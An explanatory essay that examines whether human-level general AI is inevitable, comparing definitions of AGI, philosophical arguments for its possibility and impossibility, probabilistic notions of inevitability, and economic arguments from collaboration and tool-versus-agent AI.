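# Is human-level general intelligence in machines inevitable?

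## What "human-level", "general" and "inevitable" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, learning, remembering and using language. A specialised system, such as a chess program, does only one task or a narrow family of tasks. Several companies say they aim to build AGI, and many people in and around the field believe someone inevitably will. They argue that nothing in nature seems to forbid it, that it would be enormously useful, and that if one developer holds back, a competitor will go ahead. Another argument is that people want AI that can share a task with them and adjust to their goals, knowledge and actions (a collaborating system), and that a machine able to do this in any workplace would need something close to a person's general abilities.

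*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to two separate origins. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper to describe machines usable wherever an operation would otherwise need a human mind. The computer scientist Shane Legg coined it again in 2001, without knowing of Gubrud's paper, to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Legg's definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

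### Breadth and level

The term "human-level general intelligence" combines two different properties, a system's skill and its breadth. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, separates them into performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The paper classes AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, as superhuman and narrow because it beats the world's top scientists at that one task.

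Suppose a hospital pharmacy has an AI assistant that catches dangerous drug combinations missed by specialists with twenty years' experience and writes patient leaflets in forty languages. Unlike most adults, it cannot retain what it is taught from one day to the next, so staff have to tell it every morning that the children's ward has moved. It also cannot work out from a photograph of a cluttered shelf which box is behind which, as most adults can.

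The assistant is better than the best expert at drug combinations but worse than a typical adult at remembering the ward. Averaging the two would not give the pharmacy a useful measure. "Human-level" is therefore meaningful only for a specified set of tasks and a specified comparison group, such as typical adults, trained professionals or the best experts alive.

Breadth also comes in degrees, but DeepMind's scheme has only two categories for it, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure AI systems, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) objected to this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* and proposed five levels, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. The pharmacy assistant would fall somewhere in the middle, because it is far broader than AlphaFold but still lacks basic abilities that any pharmacist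 needs.

### Definitions that give different answers

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this standard, the assistant's forgetfulness matters only to the extent that it reduces the work the assistant does for the hospital. But a system that needs a pharmacist to supervise it is hardly autonomous, and it does only one kind of work. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's standard near their "Virtuoso" level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults. They also object that some abilities that are part of intelligence have no clear economic value, and that law or custom might keep a machine out of a job it could do. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention autonomy or work.

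DeepMind's own scale has five levels of performance. Morris and colleagues think the level that fits most earlier ideas of AGI is "Competent AGI", which means performing at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. For writing English, the skilled adults are people who are literate and fluent in English, which makes the test harder than a comparison with the whole population. The system doesn't have to do physical tasks, but it must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help. It is therefore a serious failing that the assistant forgets what it learned each night. The system only has to demonstrate these abilities, not be deployed. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high but below 100%.

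A third approach borrows from human intelligence testing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists drew from about a century of tests, and gives each 10% of the total score. AGI requires 100%. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. These models are now old, but the scoring problem they illustrate also applies to newer ones. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, a system could reach 90% overall with a zero for memory storage and still be severely limited by it, much like the pharmacy assistant.

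Hendrycks and colleagues also define AGI separately from economic value. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once treated AGI as AI able to earn $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a machine that does almost everything better and more cheaply than people, including physical work. Replacement AI may come before or after AGI.

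Even when people agree on which abilities to test, whether a machine counts as human-level can depend heavily on which people it is compared with. The framework that Burnell and colleagues published for DeepMind in March 2026 covers ten faculties, including social cognition, and compares systems with adults who have at least an upper secondary education. It describes one hypothetical system that beats the median adult on all ten faculties and another that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. People could fairly call either one human-level, although 49% of the sample falls between those two thresholds on each faculty.

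François Chollet, an AI researcher, rejects adding up performance and defines intelligence as how efficiently a learner picks up skills that nothing has prepared it for. The assistant's forty languages would earn it little credit on that measure. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compared Chollet's definition with the others by testing one claim under each, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. A definition by task performance could support it if the tasks were chosen favourably. Under the economic definition, the claim couldn't be judged without evidence of machines replacing workers. Current systems rated "Emerging" on DeepMind's ladder, its lowest rung for AI, and the claim failed under both the psychological tests and Chollet's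 measure. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and the evidence is ageing, so the particular verdicts deserve little weight. The differences between them are harder to dismiss, because the definitions measure different things.

"AGI is inevitable" is thus several claims, some stronger than others. A lower bar for AGI makes the claim easier to defend but less important if true. Evidence that machines will soon beat most people at most written tests is, by itself, weak support for the claim that they will do most paid work unsupervised.

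### Whether AGI already exists

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) concluded that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. They start from the idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then drop demands that no individual person meets, such as perfection or mastery of every field. Johnson, in an account for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence in their argument: adequate conversation; expert work, such as winning gold medals in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discovery, which few humans achieve either. Chen and colleagues judged that the leading models had passed the first two.

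Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this changes the meaning of the term. They argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence that carries over to new situations, while test scores show success under controlled conditions, often on material close to the model's training data. Part of their evidence is now out of date, because they discounted AI's mathematical results as isolated solutions to problems of sometimes modest difficulty, and AI has since proved much deeper theorems. Those theorems don't refute the point about what AGI means, since a machine could be a superb mathematician and still fail when a routine task changes slightly.

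*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), another reply in *Nature*, argues instead that engineers know the mechanism of a language model, statistical prediction of the next piece of text, and that this mechanism explains the output without any appeal to understanding. Vannacci allows that AGI is possible in principle, but would accept as evidence of it only behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain. That test looks too strict, because every machine works through some mechanism, and a complete explanation of how a person's brain works would hardly show that the person lacked intelligence.

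In the discussion below *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, the philosopher Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, yet dismiss the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. Tim Maudlin, also a philosopher, revived an old objection to judging by behaviour alone, which is that a big enough look-up table could give all the right answers and nobody would call it intelligent. Chen and colleagues also don't require autonomy, and they compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when someone asked. OpenAI's charter does require autonomy, so the oracle would not qualify as AGI under its definition.

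So the dispute is partly about machines and largely about what the word means. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025) says the answer could be yes or no, depending on the meaning. It comes from the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superhuman AI would destroy humanity. It adds that chess programs didn't become human-level on an exact day, but clearly had by the time one could crush the world champion.

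If Chen and colleagues are right that AGI already exists, then it is possible, but it was not necessarily inevitable. A bridge that a town council approved by five votes to four exists, though one changed vote would have stopped it. To show that AGI was inevitable, someone would need to show that the other courses open to developers, funders and governments would also have led to it. Under a stricter definition of AGI, which current systems do not meet, the question is still about the future.

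### Four strengths of claim

People use "inevitable" to mean quite different things, which we can distinguish with a little notation. A(n) is the event that somebody builds AGI, by some stated definition, within n years. A defeater is anything that would keep a possible technology from being built, such as a disaster, a lack of will or deliberate prevention.

- AGI is possible if no law of nature rules it out. This carries no date and no probability.
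- AGI is likely by a date if P(A(n)) is high, counting everything that people might do in the meantime, including trying to stop it.
- AGI is inevitable unless stopped if P(A(n) | no defeater) is close to 1.
- AGI is inevitable whatever is done if P(A(n) | c) is close to 1 for every course of action c that is open to people.

The third claim is much weaker than it sounds, because it leaves out how likely a defeater is. If AGI has a 99% chance of arriving within thirty years without a defeater, and there is a 30% chance of a defeater, the overall probability is 0.99 × 0.7, or about 69%. People would ordinarily call that likely rather than inevitable.

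The fourth claim belongs to technological determinism, the view that human choices barely alter the course of technology. People can easily move from a prediction about choices to this view without noticing the difference. Someone who says that governments will never agree to stop AI development is predicting what governments will choose. That may be correct, but the person making the prediction still accepts that a different choice would have had a different result, which the fourth claim denies.

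In *On Inevitability*, an essay mainly about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), Borretti (2026) points out that "inevitable" without a date covers the whole future of humanity, and almost anything will happen in that time. Human extinction is inevitable in this sense too, if only because of thermodynamics. Borretti suggests "n-inevitable" instead, meaning inevitable within n years, so that a person has to say whether AGI is 5-inevitable or 500-inevitable. Giving a date blocks the common but bad inference from "it will happen eventually" to "we may as well build it now". It also makes the claim refutable, since an undated prediction can never fail. Borretti thinks the dated versions are false, partly because so few companies can push the technology forward.

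### From possible to achieved

The usual case for inevitability depends on five conditions. A human-level general system must be possible. It must be useful, meaning that it does something people value better than the alternatives do. Somebody must be willing to pay for it. Somebody must try to build it. Finally, the attempt must reach human level in every area, without large gaps like the pharmacy assistant's.

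Each link can fail even if the earlier ones hold. It may be possible to build a pharmacy machine that follows the plot of a film as well as any pharmacist, but the pharmacy would gain nothing from that ability. A machine that remembered everything the staff told it would be useful, yet the hospital may not want one, because patients object or because two cheap specialised programs cover most of the need. Even where there is demand, the cost may deter developers or the law may forbid the attempt. Borretti's examples are nuclear power and ordinary housing, which are valuable but held back by regulation. Finally, developers may try for years and still not fix the machine's memory.

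Suppose each of the five links has a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held. The chance that all five hold is then 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. For that chance to reach 99%, each link would need to be about 99.8% certain. This calculation can also underestimate the chance of success, because many developers may make many attempts, which strengthens the last link, and generality might emerge as a by-product of narrower work.

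The argument from collaboration is meant to strengthen the middle of the chain by showing that what people want from AI at work already amounts to generality. It requires distinguishing tool AI, which helps people with tasks they direct, from agents, which take many steps toward a goal with little direction. Morris and colleagues place collaborators between the two on a scale of autonomy. They treat autonomy as a choice for designers and users, because a more capable system permits more autonomy but does not require it. They expect successful collaboration from either "Competent AGI" or a narrow expert system, and one of their examples is a chess program that trains a human player. They add that, to work well, collaborators may need to recognise when to ask for help and to model what other people think. A chess trainer needs some of these abilities, but only for chess. To get from collaboration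 to AGI, the argument must therefore also show that people want one partner for many kinds of work and that a set of specialised partners would not serve them nearly as well.

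## Philosophical arguments from what is possible

The case for inevitability starts from the claim that a human-level general system is possible. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made the stronger claim that there will be human-level AI "before long, absent defeaters". He defined human-level AI as at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" as within centuries. Most of the paper concerns what would happen if such machines began to design better ones, which depends on somebody building the first one. Chalmers gave two arguments that somebody will build it, one based on copying the brain and the other on evolution.

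### Copying the brain and repeating evolution

The argument from brain emulation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ seems to fit that description, and he sees no reason to exempt the brain. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to roughly reproduce a person's behaviour. He expects people will be able to do this because a computer could in principle simulate physical processes to any desired accuracy, and because scientists keep getting better at simulating living systems. An emulation would then count as human-level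 AI almost by definition, since he measures intelligence by behaviour alone.

Several well-known objections to AI do little to weaken this argument. J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, to argue that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary algorithm captures. Chalmers answers that the artificial system doesn't have to be an ordinary computer. If brains use some unusual physical process, engineers could try to use it too. John Searle and Ned Block object that an emulation might have no mind, but a machine that behaved exactly like a pharmacist would have the same effect on a hospital pharmacy whether or not it understood anything. An opponent could still hold that a non-physical mind steers the brain in ways that nothing artificial could reproduce. Chalmers finds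 little evidence for that view but doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

The timing is much less certain. Arkady Plotnitsky, a cultural theorist, objected that the brain may be too complex to emulate within the period Chalmers had in mind. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers guessed that scientists would be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for simulating whatever else in the brain matters to intelligent behaviour, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these were "seat-of-the-pants" estimates.

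The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. But people would find themselves on a planet with intelligent life however rare such planets were. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion trillion, anyone who asked how hard it was to evolve would live on a planet where it had, so its evolution here is poor evidence that it was easy. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this problem in a commentary on Chalmers's paper. The separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses is some evidence on the other side. Chalmers also had some sympathy for a principle that favours the "easy" hypothesis because it implies many more intelligent observers. But in the end he gave evolution a secondary role and rested his case mainly on emulation.

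The emulation argument makes a good case that a machine with the full range of a person's abilities is physically possible. An emulated pharmacist, for example, would remember that the children's ward had moved. The argument is weaker evidence about the systems that companies now build, which learn from data instead of copying a brain. Emulation may be a route to AGI even if learning from data is not.

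### Two arguments that it is impossible

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in their 2023 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. As Rapaport (2024) reconstructs their argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, engineers can reach human-level intelligence only by emulating the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith hold that nobody can make such a model because the brain is a complex system in a technical sense. This means, among other things, that averaging over time and space loses information about it, and that its next state depends on much more than its last one or two.

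Rapaport points out that "cannot" might mean either that nobody now knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems or that there could never be one. Landgrebe and Smith's argument requires the second meaning, but their evidence is mostly about existing methods. They offer no proof about brains comparable to the mathematical proof that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. They rely partly on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the claim that no future mathematics will help.

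Landgrebe and Smith also assume that AGI needs a perfect model, which is probably the more serious mistake. People drive, talk and deal with emergencies using partial and often wrong models of the world, and a machine only has to fall within the range of human ability. Rapaport suggests that leaving things out may even be necessary, because a system that tried to take in everything could never act. He compares the argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. The book's more specific claim that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation now looks doubtful. Rapaport observed in 2024 that ChatGPT arguably did this already, though in his view without understanding.

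Landgrebe and Smith lack a mathematical proof, which van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) tried to supply in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, and so that a human-like program is possible in principle, but they deny that engineers can find one by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, present or future. The data are pairs, each made up of a situation *s* and something a person might do in it, and they come from a probability distribution D. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would:

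Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the description of a situation. If 5 behaviours out of 100 would be human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time. The program has to beat 5% by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Dr. Ingenia's own probability of success only has to meet the same lenient standard.

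The proof connects this task to a puzzle that is intractable, which means that the resources needed to solve it become astronomical for all but small cases. (As usual in this field, that rests on the unproved but widely held assumption that a large class of hard problems has no fast general solution.) In the puzzle, someone receives strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. The argument then runs:

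1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for the learning task.
2. Give the method the labelled strings, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program that comes out on fresh strings, and repeat the whole process enough times to make bad luck unlikely.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, then almost certainly none exists.
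5. The method would therefore solve the intractable puzzle quickly, which is a contradiction, so there is no such method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", a system that seems human in loose tests but fails rigorous ones. They say it is false and misleading to claim that AGI is inevitable in the foreseeable future.

The proof's key assumption is about D, the pattern that the method has to learn. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that the proof uses D in two different senses. In the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, D is the pattern of what people do in the situations they meet. But the proof also gives the method arbitrary labelled strings, which makes sense only if the method can learn from every D that a fast program can sample from.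 Human behaviour is far more orderly than many of those patterns. A person's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on strings unlike anything people have done, such as the output of a cryptographic function. The proof therefore establishes only that no fast method can learn every such D, which computer scientists already knew.

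Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection. Every step of the proof still holds, yet neural networks have learned to label ImageNet photographs. A similar substitution would "prove" that no machine can learn to tell pictures that are dark on average from pictures that are light, which is trivially easy. A class of problems can be intractable even when the particular problem someone needs to solve is tractable.

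Repairing the proof would take a precise mathematical description of human behaviour and a demonstration that behaviour fitting that description is hard to learn. One objection is that people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results no machine could learn to predict. Guerzhoy replies that the written working would be part of the data and might make learning easier. Removing the working would make the problem artificial, like asking a machine to predict encrypted messages without the secret key. Learning systems also have inductive biases, which are built-in leanings that help them learn some kinds of data. The design of certain neural networks, for example, suits them to natural images. Nobody has ruled out a bias that would suit human behaviour.

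Language models give another reason to doubt that the theorem applies to people. The theorem's bar is only just above chance, and these models predict the next word of human writing far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that success in simple situations is compatible with hopeless failure as situations approach real-world complexity. That may be true, but it would depend on facts about human behaviour, and the proof contains none. Even a repaired proof would not rule out brain emulation, because Dr. Ingenia receives only samples of behaviour, not data from inside the brain. Nor would it rule out a machine that did people's tasks as well as they do but in entirely different ways.

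### From "can" to "will"

Neither impossibility argument succeeds, but their failure does not make AGI inevitable. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that a machine can learn human behaviour, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. Refuting a proof that AGI is impossible does not show that it is possible, and possibility is only one of the conditions AGI has to meet. In the earlier example, where each of the five conditions had a 90% chance of holding, certainty that AGI is possible would raise the overall chance only from 59% to about 66%.

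Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's line that "possible in principle bakes no bread". They also argue that anyone who calls AGI inevitable must prove that a workable procedure for finding it exists and that they have that procedure. This requirement, which doesn't depend on the theorem, is too strict for an ordinary forecaster, who can reasonably expect engineers to discover methods that nobody has yet. It is fairer to apply it to someone who claims certainty.

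Chalmers argues from "can" to "will" largely by definition. A defeater, in Chalmers's sense, is something that stops intelligent systems from using an existing capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war, a nanotechnological accident or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. People might not want human-level AI when it came close, or they might prevent it by legal, financial or military means. The underlying assumption, given in a footnote, is that people who can do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and circumstances are reasonably favourable. So "absent defeaters, people will build it" means roughly that they will build it if they can, if they want to enough and if circumstances allow. That is hard to deny, but it leaves open whether they will want to.

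The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, complained after a talk by Chalmers that "absent defeaters" just meant absent anything that might get in the way. This is a little unfair, because Chalmers doesn't count technical failure as a defeater. If people tried hard for a thousand years and still could not emulate a brain, the argument would be wrong. Chalmers concedes that the boundary is blurry, because a lack of resources could be either a defeater or a sign that people never had the capacity.

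Chalmers's conclusion is therefore of the "inevitable unless stopped" kind, and losing interest counts as a way of stopping. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, but found it far from obvious that there would be any defeaters. He was also unsure whether active prevention could last indefinitely.

Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity*. Under this conjecture, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" unless scientific and technological development efforts "effectively cease". He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where someone pours the sand determines which parts fill first, but the whole box fills if the pouring continues. He argues that a neglected technology becomes easier to develop as knowledge and instruments improve elsewhere,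 until even a tiny effort is enough.

The conjecture's condition is that research in general continues, not research on any one technology. A war that ended science would not refute the conjecture, but a permanent ban on AGI alone might. Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture would be false if an important capability stayed out of reach however long people tried, or if it depended on a technology that people could have developed but never did. The sandbox picture makes this second possibility easy to forget, because nothing in it keeps one corner covered. An argument that uses the conjecture to show that a ban on AGI must eventually fail is therefore circular.

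The conjecture also implies less about AGI than it seems to, because it is about capabilities rather than particular machines. If a collection of specialised systems could diagnose illnesses, teach children and design bridges, people would have all those capabilities without a general system. Bostrom adds that people may not use a capability they obtain. He also treats the general view behind the conjecture as compatible with a rerun of history in which the Industrial Revolution never happened. *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, leaves out the words "important basic" and so covers every technological capability that physics allows. That version is much harder to believe, since it includes countless things that nobody would ever bother to make.

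Some sayings are looser versions of these arguments, without the conditions. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, cite "Gabor's Law", that everything technologically possible ends up being realised, as one reason the industry keeps pursuing AGI. They don't treat the matter as settled, and write that expert forecasts are not enough to establish an inevitable trajectory. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the *New York Times* in 2019 that "Technology happens because it is possible". According to the newsletter Obsolete, he was consciously paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb.

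The principle that everything possible happens contradicts itself if it covers events as well as inventions. No law of nature forbids an effective, permanent worldwide ban on AGI starting next year, and perhaps none forbids AGI in 2060, but the two can't both happen. Someone could restrict the principle to technologies, most of which can coexist, but would then need evidence that people eventually build every feasible one, and people have left some unbuilt.

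Altman's "because" is also a mistake. Every technology has to be possible before anyone can build it, so possibility cannot explain why people built one and not another. The laws of physics allowed microchips in 1800 as well as in 1960, but by 1960 people's knowledge had changed, as had what they would pay for and what they tried to make. Obsolete similarly replies to Altman that technology is the product of deliberate human choices.

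### Whether enough time would make it certain

A more careful defender of inevitability might not care when AGI arrives. Over a long enough time, the thought goes, anything that has a chance of happening will happen. Whether this is true depends on how the chance changes from year to year. Let p₁ be the chance that somebody builds AGI in the first year, p₂ the chance in the second year if nobody has built it yet, and so on. The chance that it has happened by year N is then

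1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

The defender is right if the yearly chance stays at 1%, because the cumulative chance is then about 63% after 100 years and 99% after 500, and it keeps rising towards 100%.

Now suppose that the chance is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, to 5%, 2.5% and so on. It never reaches zero, so AGI always remains possible, but the chance that anybody ever builds it is only about 19%. The yearly chances add up to 20%, and the chance that something ever happens cannot exceed the sum of its yearly chances. Unless the chance reaches 100% in some year, AGI is certain in the long run only if the yearly chances add up to infinity.

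Even then, AGI could take a very long time to arrive. If the chance of it arriving in a given year, assuming it has not already, is 10% in the first year, half the first-year figure in the second, a third of that figure in the third and so on, the yearly chances add up to infinity and AGI is eventually certain. But the chance that it has arrived would be only about 41% after a century and 53% after a thousand years, and would take longer than the present age of the universe to reach 99%.

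The yearly chance might fall for several reasons. Researchers tend to try the most promising methods first, so if those fail, the remaining ones are probably worse. Investors may leave after a disappointment, and Chalmers notes that AI's history up to 2010 was a long series of optimistic predictions followed by disappointments. Growth in computing power could run into limits on energy or money. Specialised systems might meet most of the demand for AI. Governments might restrict the research and get better at enforcing the restrictions.

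Repeated failure to build AGI would also be evidence that it is out of reach. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI is within reach, with a 2% chance of success each year if it is, and a 20% chance that it is permanently out of reach. They should put the chance of success in the first year at 1.6%. After a century of failure, they should put the chance of success in the next year at about 0.7%. Their original estimate that AGI will ever be built cannot exceed 80%, however long a period they consider.

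A disaster could end the attempts, a case that Bostrom's condition excludes. If each year brings a 1% chance of AGI and a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that permanently ends advanced technology, then even with unlimited time, the chance that AGI comes first is two in three.

The yearly chance can also rise. In 2010 Chalmers wrote that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms, and AI's progress since then suggests that the chance is higher now. Bostrom's point that neglected technologies become easier also implies a rising chance, which makes it hard to prevent AGI for ever. Even a ban that cut the yearly chance from 1% to 0.1% and held it there would leave a 63% chance of AGI within a thousand years. Within a century, though, the chance would be about 10%, compared with 63% without the ban.

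## Theoretical arguments from what is useful

Even if AGI is possible, it will be built only if somebody wants it enough to pay for it. People who call AGI inevitable often assume that somebody will, because a machine that can help with anything is worth more than one that can help with a few things. Thompson (2026) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that the more tasks people can delegate to a system, the more reason they have to create it. This incentive doesn't necessarily lead all the way to human level. One argument that it does is that people want AI partners, and a good partner needs a person's general abilities. Another is that people will eventually prefer AI that does the whole job without them.

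### What a good partner needs

People who ask for help leave most of what they mean unsaid and expect the helper to work out the rest from the situation and from what the helper knows about them. Thompson points out that this saves effort, since it would be impractical to spell out what to do in every possible circumstance. A lawyer whose car is making an odd noise just asks a mechanic to fix it. Finding the fault and explaining exactly how to repair it would take the lawyer far more effort.

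Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Meta, argued in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, that intelligent assistants need human-level AI. He expected assistants to handle all of people's dealings with the digital world in the near future. They would answer every question, help in daily life and understand each user's preferences, like "a staff of smart 'people'". He argued that such assistants must understand how the world works, remember, reason and plan. He thought machines were nowhere near this in 2024, since a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table at the first attempt and no robot could. He had no doubt that machines would eventually surpass people in every domain, but he gave no date.

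*Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AI* (Stefik, 2023) describes in more detail what partners need, using ten challenges that Gary Klein and colleagues drew up in 2004 for machines that work in close-knit teams. A partner has to maintain a shared understanding of the work ("common ground") and repair it when it breaks down. It has to model the task and its teammates well enough to notice when someone is in trouble. It also has to predict what its teammates will do and be predictable itself. Other challenges include taking direction, negotiating goals and limiting the effort that coordination takes.

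One of Stefik's examples shows why these requirements seem to call for general intelligence. A customer keeps telephoning a technician about black fluid dripping into a wood stove. The technician asks about the type of wood and the installation, but the answers don't reveal the cause. The technician then visits the house and finds a five-ounce fishing weight hanging from the air damper. The customer's wife had suggested it because the damper clinked, and the customer says the technician never asked about it. Knowing about stoves was not enough to diagnose the problem over the telephone, because the cause involved fishing tackle and someone's dislike of a noise.

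At its strongest, the argument from collaboration runs like this:

1. People want AI that can share their work, and will pay more for a better partner.
2. Their requests are open-ended, so a partner has to fill in what they leave out.
3. The missing information can come from any part of life, including what other people know, want and mistakenly believe.
4. Making a partner better therefore means widening what it understands and can do, and this process has no natural stopping point short of human breadth.
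5. So developers who keep improving AI partners will end up building human-level general intelligence.

The first three steps are plausible. The fourth is much weaker, partly because the person in a partnership already has general intelligence. Stefik describes how the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded his working day before proposing "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, for example by finding information and plotting graphs. He wanted computers to take over that work while people set the goals, formed hypotheses and judged the results. A computer could be extremely useful to Licklider without being able to do his part of the work.

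The argument also fails to distinguish requests that leave the method open from requests that leave the subject open. The lawyer lets the mechanic choose how to fix the car, but doesn't want the mechanic to draft contracts as well. The mechanic needs some general understanding to make sense of "an odd noise", but much less than a person has.

Being a good partner doesn't require human-level skill either. In another of Stefik's examples, a toddler sees his father standing at a closet with his arms full of presents, and runs over to open the door. The child has grasped what his father wants, what hands can do and what happens to things people drop. It has been hard to give machines this kind of understanding. But the toddler couldn't do a paid job, so the ability to help is quite different from the ability to match adults at most cognitive tasks.

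A defender could reply that a toddler is a good partner only at the closet, and that surprises like the fishing weight never run out. That seems right, but a stove company could deal with the fishing weight by adding the question "Have you attached anything to the stove?" to its script. Each such fix covers one kind of surprise, and the remaining ones get rarer. Whether the company goes on until its system understands everything a person understands depends on what the next improvement is worth, which isn't part of the argument.

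### Tools and agents

If a person supplies the general intelligence in a partnership with AI, an employer might want to know what happens when that person leaves. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that AI that acts on its own will tend to displace AI that only advises. Gwern writes that people want to get to their destination without driving, rather than get good advice about the route.

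The economic part of the case rests on Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science. If AI does a share p of a job and does it s times faster than a person, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a job takes a person 100 hours and AI does 90 hours' worth of it 100 times faster, that part takes 0.9 hours. The person still needs 10 hours for the rest, so the whole job takes 10.9 hours, which is only about 9 times faster. The table shows what happens if the AI gets faster or takes over more of the job.

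| Share of the job done by AI | Speed of the AI compared with a person | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 times | 9.2 times |
| 90% | 1,000 times | 9.9 times |
| 95% | 100 times | 16.8 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times | 100 times |

Making the AI ten times faster speeds up the job very little, because the person is now the bottleneck. Removing the person makes the job almost eleven times faster. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the software can at most double the firm's speed.

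People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", each team combines people and computers. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. As the programs improved, the people did less, and from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Experiments are needed to determine whether people now improve or worsen the results of AI in other kinds of work.

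*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that agents will be more intelligent as well as more useful. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, run its own tests and decide how long to think about a question. An agent could also do anything a tool does, by giving advice and taking no other action, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. As Gwern acknowledges, this holds only if the agent has learned when not to act. The argument also leaves out the harm done by an agent that acts when it shouldn't.

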